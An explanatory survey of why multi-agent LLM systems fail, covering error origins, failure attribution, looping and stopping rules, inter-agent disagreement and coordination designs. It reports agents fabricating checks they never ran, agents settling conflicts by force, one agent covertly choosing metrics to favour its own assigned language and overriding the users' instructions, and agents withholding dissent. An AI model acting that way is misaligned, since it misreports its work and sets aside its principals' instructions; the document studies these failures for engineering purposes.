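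A wrong goal is harder to notice because later checks may use it too. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 59 failed runs of CaptainAgent, a system in which a manager assembles a group of experts. In about 20% of them, the error entered at the start, mostly because the manager garbled the task or gave the group a different one. The experts could then solve the wrong problem and confirm that their solution was correct. This is another reason to show the critic the user's original request.

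It is hard to say how often a bad plan is the only problem. In 56 of the study's 95 failed runs, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or a stopping rule, but many of those runs probably contained faulty steps as well. Enforcing the plan does not answer the question either. Oota and colleagues' agents still failed many programming tasks when software made them follow a plan, and some of those failures could be due to badly written code.

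### Where errors enter a run

In a study published in November 2026, Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the earliest error whose effects reached the final failure. They used the language model Claude to read each run and record where the error began, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it and what might have stopped it.

Errors usually occurred early. In the 88 runs where the researchers could measure position by step, the median error occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run's length. A 100-step run with both median values would have an error at step 18 and a visible failure around step 85.

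Of the 95 errors, 42% were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a check the agent had never made or giving a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key. A further 11% were misread or overlooked observations.

In 31% of runs, an agent or a tool detected a problem, but no response fully corrected the error. Usually the orchestrator changed the next action but kept the false assumption behind it. For example, suppose a travel-planning agent's plan assumes that a 10:00 boat leaves at noon. After missing the boat, the agent might choose a faster train for the next day and still arrive after 10:00. The plan optimiser needs to receive the false assumption as well as the failed step.

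For each run, the annotator also judged which controls would have detected the error and been able to act on it. The table lists the controls that would have done so in at least 20% of runs. The last column gives the number of runs in which each control was the most direct remedy.

| Control | Would have reached | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% | 11 runs |
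| Requirements and permissions fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
| Rule for ending a stalled run | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | None |
| Rules that restrict actions during the run | 32% | 3 runs |
| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |

These figures are estimates of what each control could have done, since the researchers did not rerun the agents with the controls in place. The 74% for an independent judge is probably too high, because a real judge can read the evidence and still miss the error. Requiring a source for every stored fact is a more mechanical control and would have caught many of the fabrications.

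Checkpoints did poorly by comparison. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but a checkpoint would have addressed the error in only one, presumably because saving a state doesn't help detect when to restore it. In the 56 runs where the plan, brief or stopping rule was at fault, a restored agent would have repeated the problem.

The study also reports no human check of the annotations, and nearly all the runs came from two systems answering questions. None of the runs changed a shared or outside system, so we can learn little from the results about errors that are hard to undo.

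### Finding the agent and step at fault

Failure attribution means finding which agent and which step caused a run to fail. The usual starting point is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues. It contains 184 failed runs, 126 from CaptainAgent and 58 from Magentic-One, a team with an orchestrator and agents for browsing, reading files, and writing and running code. People labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. The best automatic method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time.

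Finding the step that caused a failure is hard partly because a failure may not have a single starting point. Suppose a planner writes down the wrong date, an executor books a train for that date, and a critic approves the booking. Correcting any of the three might save the trip. Wang, Wen and colleagues compared the earliest error they identified in each of 88 runs with the human label. The two matched exactly in 45% of runs and were within one step in 59%. The error they identified came before the labelled one in 37 runs, usually because the labelled step acted on a mistake already in the plan. In 34 of their 95 runs, a second, independent error also contributed to the failure.

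The benchmark's human annotators also blamed agents for some failures of the surrounding software. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a call by the orchestrator and stopped the run. In 25 of these, the software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. An attribution method can therefore score well on these runs by naming an agent that did not produce the final answer. Developers should record crashes separately before looking for an agent to blame.

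In *MAESTRO* (2026), several models asked to identify the causes of failures disagreed, even though they received the same final responses, correct answers and definitions of failure. Many faulty runs also finish without an error message. Training models to identify causes better is difficult because few failures have labelled root causes, according to *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026). The same paper argues that the failures of any one system tend to recur, so developers could start by comparing a new failure with their own past ones.

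Lu and Zhang tested whether a diagnosis leads to a successful repair, which is more useful to a developer than a matching label. Their method, MARS, uses the kind of tree search that some plan optimisers use:

1. A model judge compares the failed run with 14 failure patterns based on MAST, suggests a cause and scores the run's progress from 0 to 1.
2. A second model call reviews the diagnosis. If it agrees that there is a fault, it chooses a step to return to and writes a suggested fix.
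3. The software restores the saved state at that step, adds the suggestion to the next agent's prompt and lets the team continue for a limited number of steps.
4. The judge scores the new partial run, and the search uses the scores to decide which version to extend or repair next.

On GAIA, MARS raised the success rate of teams using GPT-5.4-mini from 35.8% to 60.0% by repairing 40 of 106 failed runs. DoVer, an earlier repair method, reached 51.5%. On AssistantBench, MARS doubled the success rate from 21.2% to 42.4%.

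MARS received only runs that had already failed, so it could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In ordinary use, someone would first have to find out which runs had failed. A successful repair also doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right, because a new attempt can succeed for other reasons. The main comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, rerunning the whole team without a diagnosis.

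## Why loops stall or repeat, and how they are made to stop

A planner and critic loop can keep revising an answer that was already right, repeat a step that achieves nothing, or stop before the work is done. A limit on rounds keeps the loop from running indefinitely, but the orchestrator can't use it to judge whether another round would help.

### What another round does to accuracy

Let *p* be the share of answers that are right before a round, *a* the chance that the round corrects a wrong answer, and *b* the chance that it spoils a right one. Wrong answers make up a share of 1 − *p*, so the round gains (1 − *p*)*a* and loses *pb*:

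*p*(next) = *p* + (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

Accuracy stops changing when the gain equals the loss, which happens at the resting point

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives this formula for agents that read one another's answers. The same arithmetic applies to one model that revises its own work.

With *a* at 0.3 and *b* at 0.1, the resting point is 0.75. A loop that starts at 0.60 rises to 0.66 after one round and 0.696 after two, while a loop that starts at 0.85 falls to 0.81 after one. The same critic therefore helps a weak planner and harms a strong one. Each round closes 40% of the remaining distance to the resting point, so from 0.60 the first four rounds add 6.0, 3.6, 2.2 and 1.3 percentage points.

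This may be what happened to GPT-4 in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where its accuracy on school mathematics fell with each of two rounds of self-review. A model that corrected 32% of its wrong answers and made 6% of its right ones wrong would show the same fall, because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones. Two rounds are too few to test the formula, because some pair of rates fits almost any fall of this shape.

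The formula assumes that *a* and *b* stay constant from round to round and don't depend on how many other agents are right. In real loops, *a* probably falls, because early rounds fix the easy mistakes and leave the hard ones. As *a* falls, so does the resting point. A developer can estimate both rates by running the loop on tasks with known answers, but should calculate them separately for each round.

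An external check raises the resting point if the orchestrator keeps only the revisions that pass it. Suppose a test suite accepts 90% of the revisions that repair a wrong answer and 20% of those that spoil a right one. The effective repair and spoiling rates become 0.27 and 0.02, and the resting point rises from 0.75 to 0.93. The loop that started at 0.85 now rises to about 0.87 after one round. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the resting point approaches 1 as the check's false acceptance rate approaches zero.

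### Making the same call again

The simplest way for an agent to get stuck is to repeat itself. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one, with the same arguments and the same result. Its detector ignores differences in spacing and argument order. The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one such call.

In one example, an agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server and gets the coordinates 3,0. Later it runs the same search twice more and gets 3,0 each time, because it hasn't marked that server as visited. The loop ends when the agent marks it.

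Most of the experiments used the small open model Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into tasks requiring many tool calls. The model looped in 29.0% of runs when it could see its full history, 57.3% when the harness summarised the history each time it passed 4,096 tokens, and 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens. Larger models also looped more often when their history was summarised. On tasks long enough to need a summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 33.1% of runs without one and 61.9% with one.

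An agent is much more likely to repeat an action if it loses the record of that action. Chen and colleagues took 300 points at which the agent was about to act and either kept or deleted its latest call and result. The agent repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it.

Adding a list of past actions to the agent's summary barely reduced looping. Several versions, including a trace of every call and a ledger of actions already tried, left loop rates between 52.0% and 62.7%, and the ledger did worst. At points where the agent had looped, it repeated the action 43.3% of the time with no record, 16.5% with a one-line statement in the summary, and 15.3% with the original record in view, so the wording of the record wasn't the cause. A record lowers the risk of repetition at each step, but the remaining risk adds up over a long run. The record's effect also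 fades. In another test, the agent repeated an action 4.9% of the time straight after running it, but 16.5% of the time at the later point where it had looped.

Chen and colleagues therefore trained the model itself. Their method, DeLoop, builds its training data from the agent's own runs:

1. Run the agent on practice tasks and find each looping action.
2. Look further along the same run for the first action that is different and isn't itself a repeat. If there is none, discard the example.
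3. Pair the two actions with the history that preceded the loop. The repeat is the action to avoid, and the later action is the one to prefer.
4. Train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation.

None of this requires correct answers or a critic. Training on 8,000 pairs cut the loop rate on CodeGym from 57.3% to 6.1%. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for each looping action cut it only to 15.0%, and training the model only to imitate the preferred actions cut it to 37.7%. The preferred action also has to suit the situation. When the researchers replaced it with a random action from the same history, the loop rate was still about 42%.

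Fewer loops didn't always mean more completed tasks. Qwen3-8B's success rate barely changed, from 25.1% before training to 25.9% after, although the 14B and 32B versions each gained about seven percentage points. The clearer benefit was shorter runs, with the 8B model's average falling from 15.0 steps to 4.7.

Part of that saving came from answering sooner. At points where the untrained agent had looped, the share of next actions that submitted a final answer rose from 3.6% to 24.0%. Answering sooner did no harm on the 164 tasks that the trained agent answered within four steps on average. The trained agent solved 30.1% of them, the same share as the untrained agent had solved in 13 steps. Training with a higher learning rate cut the loop rate to 0.7% and the average run to 1.6 steps, but success fell to 19.3%. Developers shouldn't use the loop rate as their only target, because an agent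 can avoid loops by giving up at once.

### Repetition in runs that succeed

Runs with loops fail more often. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. Some of that gap must come from task difficulty, because hard tasks take longer and give the agent more chances to repeat itself.

Repetition in a looser sense is also common in successful runs. In the January 2026 figures for Gemini 3 Flash in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, it appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied 310 runs of the same kind in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* and found repetition in over 90% of the successful runs by Kimi K2, an open model. They point out that an engineer may check the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering, and suggest that Gemini sometimes fails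 because it doesn't repeat enough.

That explanation may be too generous. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* examined repeated tool calls and found none that were useful second looks. Most were failed calls that the agent retried without correcting them, so it seems a successful run can still contain a lot of waste.

Unchanged results are a better sign of a stalled loop than repeated calls. In Chen and colleagues' runs, 30% of the agent's repeated calls returned something new before training, and 70% did afterwards. The trained agent still checked on things that might have changed, but rarely made calls whose results it already had.

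Even exact loops are an imperfect sign of failure. When Chen and colleagues made the untrained model choose its words more randomly, the loop rate rose from 57.3% to 63.3%, but the success rate also rose, from 25.1% to 29.3%. That was a single run of 300 tasks, so the rise in success could be chance.

### Alternating, deferring and objecting

Some loops are harder to spot because each step differs from the one before.

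A loop can alternate between two plans when the fix for one fault causes another. In the seaside trip, the second plan costs €590 with a guesthouse. Suppose the traveller also wants to sleep within walking distance of the beach. The critic rejects the guesthouse as too far away, so the optimiser goes back to the hotel, which raises the total to €660. The critic rejects that plan for exceeding the €600 limit, and the optimiser brings back the guesthouse. Every verdict is correct, but the loop could run forever. The optimiser needs to consider both objections together. It could then look for €60 in savings elsewhere or ask the traveller which requirement matters more.

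Chen and colleagues measured a related pattern, in which an agent switches from one set of arguments to another and back within three calls. It appeared in only 3.3% of tasks with the full history, but the odds of failure were about three times as high in those tasks, compared with 1.6 times as high for exact loops. The threefold estimate is rough because it is based on so few cases.

Agents can also defer to each other. A user quoted in LlamaIndex's *The Perils of Infinite Loops in a Multi-Agent System* had set up separate agents for addition and multiplication. When asked to multiply the last answer by two, the system kept transferring the request to an agent that kept requesting a transfer. A post on DEV Community describes another loop in AutoGen, where agents running on weaker models keep thanking each other after finishing a task, and the conversation never ends because none of them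 writes the agreed stop word.

Agents that share a database or document can keep triggering each other without any handoff. One writes a finding, another responds to it, and the first responds to that. Anthropic calls these reactive loops and notes that the usual fixes for duplicated work, such as locking a file while one agent edits it, don't stop them.

In other cases no agent acts. tianpan.co's *The Agentic Deadlock* (2026) compares this to deadlock in ordinary software, where each process waits for something that another one holds. For example, a planner might wait for prices before choosing dates while an executor waits for dates before looking up prices. A token limit won't end this, because waiting agents use no tokens, so the orchestrator needs a time limit.

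Critics raise endless small objections because they are told to find faults, and they can nearly always find one. A critic might object to the order of two sentences, then object to the new order in the next round. If it objects to a sound plan in 90% of rounds, the plan has a 59% chance of still not being accepted after five rounds.

To keep minor objections from prolonging the loop, the critic should label each objection as blocking or optional. A blocking objection must name the requirement that the plan breaks, and only blocking objections trigger another round. The critic can still present a matter of taste as a requirement, so the orchestrator should check the cited requirement against the original list.

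### Stopping too soon

A loop that ends early may look like a success until someone reads the result. In many systems the agent decides when to finish. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes ordinary sessions with its coding agent, in which the user writes a prompt and Claude judges when the task is complete. Software Mansion's *Designing Loops* contrasts this with goal-based loops, which end when a verifier confirms the goal or the turns run out.

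The same model can both stop too early and fail to stop. In Sebin and colleagues' study, premature termination was 46 percentage points more common in Kimi K2's failed runs than in its successful ones, and failing to recognise when to stop was 43 points more common. Telling the model to persist longer might reduce the first problem but worsen the second. In about a quarter of its failed runs, the model also drifted off the task, typically when a tool returned a minor error and the model began debugging its own scripts instead of the system it was supposed to diagnose.

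In a follow-up to their taxonomy, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) recommend moving the exit conditions out of the model and into ordinary code, and basing them on evidence from tools. For example, the code could let an agent that repairs a server finish only when the alert has cleared. For the seaside trip, it could require a booking reference for every item. Neither condition proves that the work is good, but an agent can't meet either just by announcing that it has finished.

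One experiment in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* supports putting control in code. In its diagnostic system, EoG, a program chooses which part of a computer network to examine next, keeps the records and ends the run, while a language model only judges each part. With GPT-5.1, at least two of three attempts found the true cause in 88.6% of cases. When the model instead had to follow the whole procedure from a prompt, that fell to 2.9%. The program did much more than decide when to stop, so the result doesn't show how much the stopping rule contributed.

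### Limiting rounds and keeping the best version

The basic loop includes a cap on rounds, and the accuracy formula can help set it. With the rates used earlier, four rounds raise accuracy from 0.60 to 0.73, and all later rounds combined could add only two percentage points. But the same cap applies to every run, so it may cut off a plan that was one correction from acceptance, and it lets a run that stalled in the first round use all the remaining rounds.

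The critic also needs an acceptance threshold, such as a minimum score or the absence of blocking objections. Each extra round gives a faulty plan another chance to get past the critic. If the critic accepts faulty plans 20% of the time, its errors are independent, and the planner never repairs the fault, a faulty plan has a 67% chance of being accepted within five rounds. A stricter threshold lowers this risk but makes the critic reject more sound plans. A plan that passes only after several rejections is worth showing to a second critic that hasn't seen the earlier verdicts.

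The last version is not necessarily the best, as some of Anthropic's design runs showed, when a middle version was preferable. An orchestrator can allow for this by keeping the best version so far:

1. Save the first version as the best so far.
2. After each revision, compare the new version with the saved one, preferably with an external check.
3. If the new version is better, save it in place of the old one. If not, discard it and start the next revision from the saved version.
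4. Stop after a fixed number of rounds without an improvement, and return the saved version.

This lowers *b*, the chance that a round does lasting damage. But a rule that rejects every temporary loss would also block improvements that make things worse at first. Reorganising a program, for example, might break ten tests before fixing twenty. The orchestrator can let such a change run for several rounds on a separate copy before making the comparison. The method also works only when changes can still be undone.

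### Detecting a stall

To end a stalled run before it reaches the cap, the orchestrator has to detect that nothing is changing. It can do this with little computation by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from texts. Identical texts always have the same hash.

1. After each round, write out the shared state: the current plan, the finished subtasks and the open objections. Leave out the time and anything else that changes on its own.
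2. Calculate the hash and compare it with every earlier one.
3. If it matches the previous hash, the round changed nothing. If it matches an older one, the loop has come back to a state it had left.
4. On the first match, send the optimiser all the versions in the cycle with the objections to each. On the second, stop.

The comparison has to include every earlier state. Sample code in another DEV Community post raises an alarm only if all the states recorded in the past 60 seconds have the same hash. This would detect a loop whose state never changes but miss the trip that alternates between hotel and guesthouse, because that produces two hashes. Even comparing every earlier state misses a plan that the optimiser keeps rewording without changing its content. It can also raise a false alarm while an agent waits for a slow test to finish.

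OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, applies the same idea to single actions. Chen and colleagues report that its stuck detector flags an agent when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. This avoids most false alarms, but this rule alone would have missed the agent on the server grid, which never made the search more than twice in a row. It would also miss an agent that alternates between two calls or changes an unimportant argument each time.

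EoG has a different safeguard against alternation. It labels each part of a network as the origin of a fault, a symptom or healthy, and new evidence about one part can change the labels of its neighbours. The controlling program counts the changes to each label and, after too many, sets that label permanently to "inconclusive". This limit ensures that the run ends, but it doesn't establish which label was right, so the final report has to present the question as still open.

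*A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, by Duan, Shieh and colleagues, reports that the variety of an agent's actions narrows over tens to hundreds of turns before a loop begins. The paper measures variety with entropy, which is higher when an agent spreads its choices over more actions. Eight equally common actions give 3 bits, and two give 1 bit. The method compares the entropy of an agent's recent actions with that of runs without loops and gives a warning when the two differ by more than chance would explain. An agent that is sensibly concentrating on one problem might also trigger a warning.

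Detecting a loop doesn't stop it. Chen and colleagues tested several responses to detected loops on Qwen3-8B with summarised histories. The loop column counts only calls that the harness carried out.

| Response | Runs with a loop | Steps per run | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 15.0 | 25.1% |
| Refuse the repeated call and return the earlier result | 5.7% | 14.7 | 25.3% |
| Ask the agent to criticise itself | 55.3% | 14.6 | 24.3% |
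| Remind the agent that it is stuck | 58.7% | 14.9 | 23.7% |
| End the run | 57.3% | 13.1 | 21.7% |
| DeLoop training | 6.1% | 4.7 | 25.9% |
| DeLoop training and refusal | 1.3% | 4.8 | 27.7% |

Refusing repeated calls nearly eliminated recorded loops, but the agent still proposed such calls in 71.3% of runs, compared with 69.8% when nothing stopped it. Refusal is still useful where a second call would do harm, such as paying for the train twice, but it doesn't save the tokens spent writing the call. Reminders and self-criticism did not help this model. Ending the run when a loop was detected lost about ten successes in 300 tasks, which may be chance, or possibly because some stuck agents later recover. Current leading models are much better at following instructions, so a reminder might work on them.

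### Budgets for the whole team

Limits on individual agents can multiply. If a plan has eight subtasks with up to five rounds each, and the orchestrator may replace the plan twice, the team can use 120 rounds without exceeding any limit. AutoGen's limit on consecutive automatic replies also applies to each agent separately, and users of its group chats report loops that continue despite it, according to the DEV Community post.

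A team-wide budget puts all spending in one account:

1. Set limits on tokens, money and time for the whole run, and hold some back for assembling the final answer.
2. Before each call, an agent reserves the most that the call could cost. The program refuses the call if too little is left.
3. After the call, the program records the actual cost and returns the rest.
4. When only the held-back amount remains, the orchestrator stops new work and assembles what it has.

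Reserving tokens in advance prevents two agents from drawing on the same remaining tokens at once. The time limit ends a deadlock, which would not trigger the other limits. But a budget only limits the loss, since a run that has used much of its budget may be making steady progress while one that has used little may have stalled long ago. For agents that share a store of findings, Anthropic therefore suggests also stopping after a set number of cycles without a new finding, or having one agent decide when the store contains a good enough answer. The first rule depends on what counts as new, because agents in a reactive loop produce new text in every cycle.

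### Magentic-One's ledgers

Magentic-One, which Microsoft Research released in November 2024, was an early attempt to make an orchestrator assess progress as well as count rounds. It keeps a task ledger, which holds the facts and the plan, and a progress ledger, which describes how the work is going.

1. The orchestrator fills in the task ledger with what it knows, what it has to look up or work out, its best guesses, and a plan.
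2. At each step it fills in the progress ledger by answering five questions. Is the request complete? Is the team repeating itself? Is it making progress? Which agent should act next, and with what instruction?
3. If the request is complete, the orchestrator writes the final answer. If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, the orchestrator adds one to a stall counter.
4. If the counter passes its limit, the orchestrator considers what went wrong, updates the facts, writes a new plan and starts the agents afresh. Otherwise the chosen agent acts, and the orchestrator returns to step 2.

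Microsoft later built the design into its Agent Framework, where developers can set separate limits on rounds, stalls and fresh starts.

The stall counter can catch things that a hash can't, such as an agent that rewords the same useless search. But a language model answers the five questions, mostly from what the other agents have reported. If an executor falsely reports a booking, the orchestrator may record progress. It can also mistake a slow but necessary search for a stall and throw away useful work.

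Another risk of a fresh start is that it erases the record of what the agents have tried, along with the history that may have misled them. Chen and colleagues' agent became far more likely to repeat an action once that record was gone. The new plan should list the failed attempts and why they failed. Agents often ignore such lists, so the harness should also keep its own log of calls across fresh starts and refuse any call that would repeat a payment or another action that can't be undone.

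## Disagreement and false agreement between agents

Agents may disagree because they have different information, apply different standards of success, or have been given conflicting instructions. Each cause needs a different remedy. Agents can also agree too readily, which is harder to notice because nothing in the run indicates a problem.

### Three causes of disagreement

Suppose two agents are planning the seaside trip, and one wants the guesthouse while the other wants the hotel.

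- *Different information.* One agent has read that the guesthouse is closed for repairs. It should share the notice, and the disagreement will probably end. ConPAct does something similar when it shows a planner and an executor the entries on which their readings of a grid differ.
- *Different standards of success.* Both agents know the same facts, but one ranks lodgings by price and the other by distance from the beach. More facts won't settle this. The agents need to agree on a criterion, preferably before either knows which lodging it favours.
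- *Incompatible instructions.* The traveller told one agent to book the guesthouse, and the traveller's partner told the other to book the hotel. Neither agent has the authority to drop its instruction, so the orchestrator has to ask the travellers.

The orchestrator can find the cause of a disagreement by trying the easiest remedy first, which is to give both agents the same evidence. If they still disagree, it asks each for its criterion and the instruction behind it. If those match too, at least one agent has made a mistake, and an external check is the best way to find it.

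### Three agents with contradictory goals

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one model received incompatible instructions. Each had to rewrite the same Python backend in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. The experiment included 120 four-hour runs for each model tested.

A run could end in a truce that all three agents accepted, by force, through passivity (all but one agent refused to continue), or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or without a settlement. All the models were quick to assume that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose.

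The share of truces shows only how the runs ended and leaves out how the agents behaved before then. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the conflict was first ended by force, and the agents only later reversed this and agreed on a truce.

In many of the truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene, which is the right remedy for incompatible instructions. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and its reasoning included a warning not to be seen as "metric shopping". The losing agents then gave up their assigned languages. By then it was too late to agree on a criterion, because each agent already knew which measures would favour it. The contest was also the wrong remedy, because the users had asked for particular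 languages and not for the fastest program.

These agents had no orchestrator. An orchestrator that compared the three briefs before work began would have found that they all named the same backend. The experiment is therefore better evidence about agents that work for different people than about a team with a single planner.

### Facts that only one agent knows

A hidden-profile task tests whether a group can combine facts that are divided among its members. The facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, and each member also knows a fact that nobody else does. Only the combined facts point to the right option. *Consilience* (2026) traces the method to a 1985 study by Stasser and Titus. It also cites a meta-analysis which found that human groups talked far more about shared facts than unique ones, and found the right answer less often when the facts were divided than when everyone had all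 of them.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose a place of refuge. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a huge fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill, reached by its driveway. No private fact is decisive on its own, so an agent can easily fail to mention the one it has.

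In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority in about 85% of episodes. Groups of other models did so in 17–36%, which is below the 50% expected from picking an option at random. Single agents that had all the facts chose correctly nearly 100% of the time.

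Li and colleagues' benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 such tasks. Across 15 older models, groups answered 30.1% of the tasks correctly, while single agents with all the facts answered 80.7%. The best groups, running Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1%. Larger models and better individual reasoners didn't reliably make better groups. Anthropic found that more intelligent models did make better groups, although its figures show a jump with Mythos 5 more than a steady rise.

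To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues changed how agents communicated on 18 of the tasks.

| Communication | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with an agent that summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts and objections, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

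The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the main problem was that they didn't share the facts they held. Revealing everything worked best, but it is practical only when each agent has few facts. An agent that has read thousands of pages has to choose which facts to share.

The method in the third row is more practical. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The agents don't need to know that their information differs.

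Simply telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information helped less, raising accuracy from 23% to 47% on three tasks. Larger groups gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points for groups of three but less than one point for groups of seven, though only five tasks used groups of seven.

### When a correct minority can win

An agent can also disagree with the majority and not say so. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, calculated how much of this a group can tolerate. Their model uses three rates:

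- *c* is the chance that an agent who disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is the chance that such an agent also adopts that answer privately.
- *γ* is the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer.

If nearly everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents with the right answer by

1 + (1 − *c*)*γ* − *ca*

The correct minority grows only if *c* is below a critical rate:

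*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

With *γ* at 0.2 and *a* at 0.3, the critical rate of withheld disagreement is 40%. If agents withhold their disagreement 20% of the time, the correct minority grows by 10% per round. If they withhold it 60% of the time, the minority shrinks by 10% per round and the group settles on the wrong answer.

The researchers tested this with nine models on a hidden-profile task they designed, and asked each agent for its private answer in a separate query. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. Groups gained less from discussion the further *c* was above the critical rate. The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks.

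Honesty doesn't help if agents have already privately adopted the majority's answer. Models that reason at length before answering withheld less but adopted the majority's answer more often. They also tended to share evidence for their own choice and withhold evidence against it. Turning reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. In another test, forcing agents to state their private answers raised the gain for only one of four models, because the other three models' private and public answers already matched.

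### Copies that make the same choice

Agents can also agree without influencing each other, because copies of one model tend to do the same thing in the same situation. In an early version of an Anthropic experiment on building a game, 18 of the 30 agents, which all started at the same time, named their git branch "mvp-game-loop". When another group had to create something impressive, over half of the agents built either ray tracers or compilers that can compile themselves. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

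A duplicate name is easy to fix, but duplicated work can waste a lot of effort. When Anthropic had parallel agents build a compiler and try it on the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. In another experiment, agents sharing a limited job queue all responded to the shortage by sending requests more often. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and had only 117 jobs accepted.

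This similarity also makes voting less useful. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, a majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time, no matter how many copies vote.

### Teams that share code

In a later Anthropic experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. These agents had to build on one another's work, unlike agents that search separate code for security flaws. The study measured how many pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) each team merged, and how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents.

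Agents running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 worked in the same files, but their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned those changes. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, and both closed few of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

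Agents can have few conflicts without cooperating. If they never touch each other's files, they may not discover that two parts of the program don't fit until someone runs it. Merging their work doesn't prove that it is good either, since all the games were bad. Prompts that assigned roles or appointed a chief executive made little difference.

### Five ways to combine judgements

In May 2026, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* compared five designs that used the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and basic prompt. Without web search, each design forecast the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The Brier score averages (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

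| Design | How it makes a forecast | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential pipeline | A researcher, an analyst and a forecaster work in turn | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent ensemble | Three agents answer separately and a program combines the answers | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator and specialists | An orchestrator divides the question among three specialists and combines their answers | 0.162 | $0.31 |
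| Peer critique | Three agents see one another's answers and revise them over two rounds | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | Three agents revise for up to three rounds, or until they nearly agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

The market's prices scored 0.152, and no design beat them, probably because the agents couldn't read the news. No difference between designs was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the evidence that consensus did worst is stronger than the evidence for the other differences. Costs differed more clearly, and combining separate answers was cheaper than peer critique or an orchestrator, with no sign that it did worse.

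One of the three questions on which the designs disagreed most was about the price of crude oil, and the correct answer was yes. The pipeline gave yes a probability of 85%, the ensemble 58% and the orchestrator 55%, but peer critique gave it 12% and consensus 15%. The paper attributes the two low forecasts to pressure to agree, which it says suppressed a correct minority view. That is plausible, but these are the designs' final forecasts and don't show what each agent in peer critique initially forecast.

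Four designs gave an actress an 83–87% chance of an Oscar nomination, and she was nominated. The consensus agents began with different forecasts and settled on 35%. They had to agree before they could finish, and they could do so by compromising on a number that no evidence supported.

The sequential pipeline showed false confidence when asked whether the Buffalo Bills would win an American football game by more than 7.5 points. The other designs had no useful evidence and answered 50%, but the pipeline answered 25%, and the Bills won by more than that margin. The pipeline's first two stages had produced an analysis with no real evidence in it, and the forecaster treated it as a reason to move away from 50%. The handoff between stages should therefore state what evidence there is and allow the answer "none".

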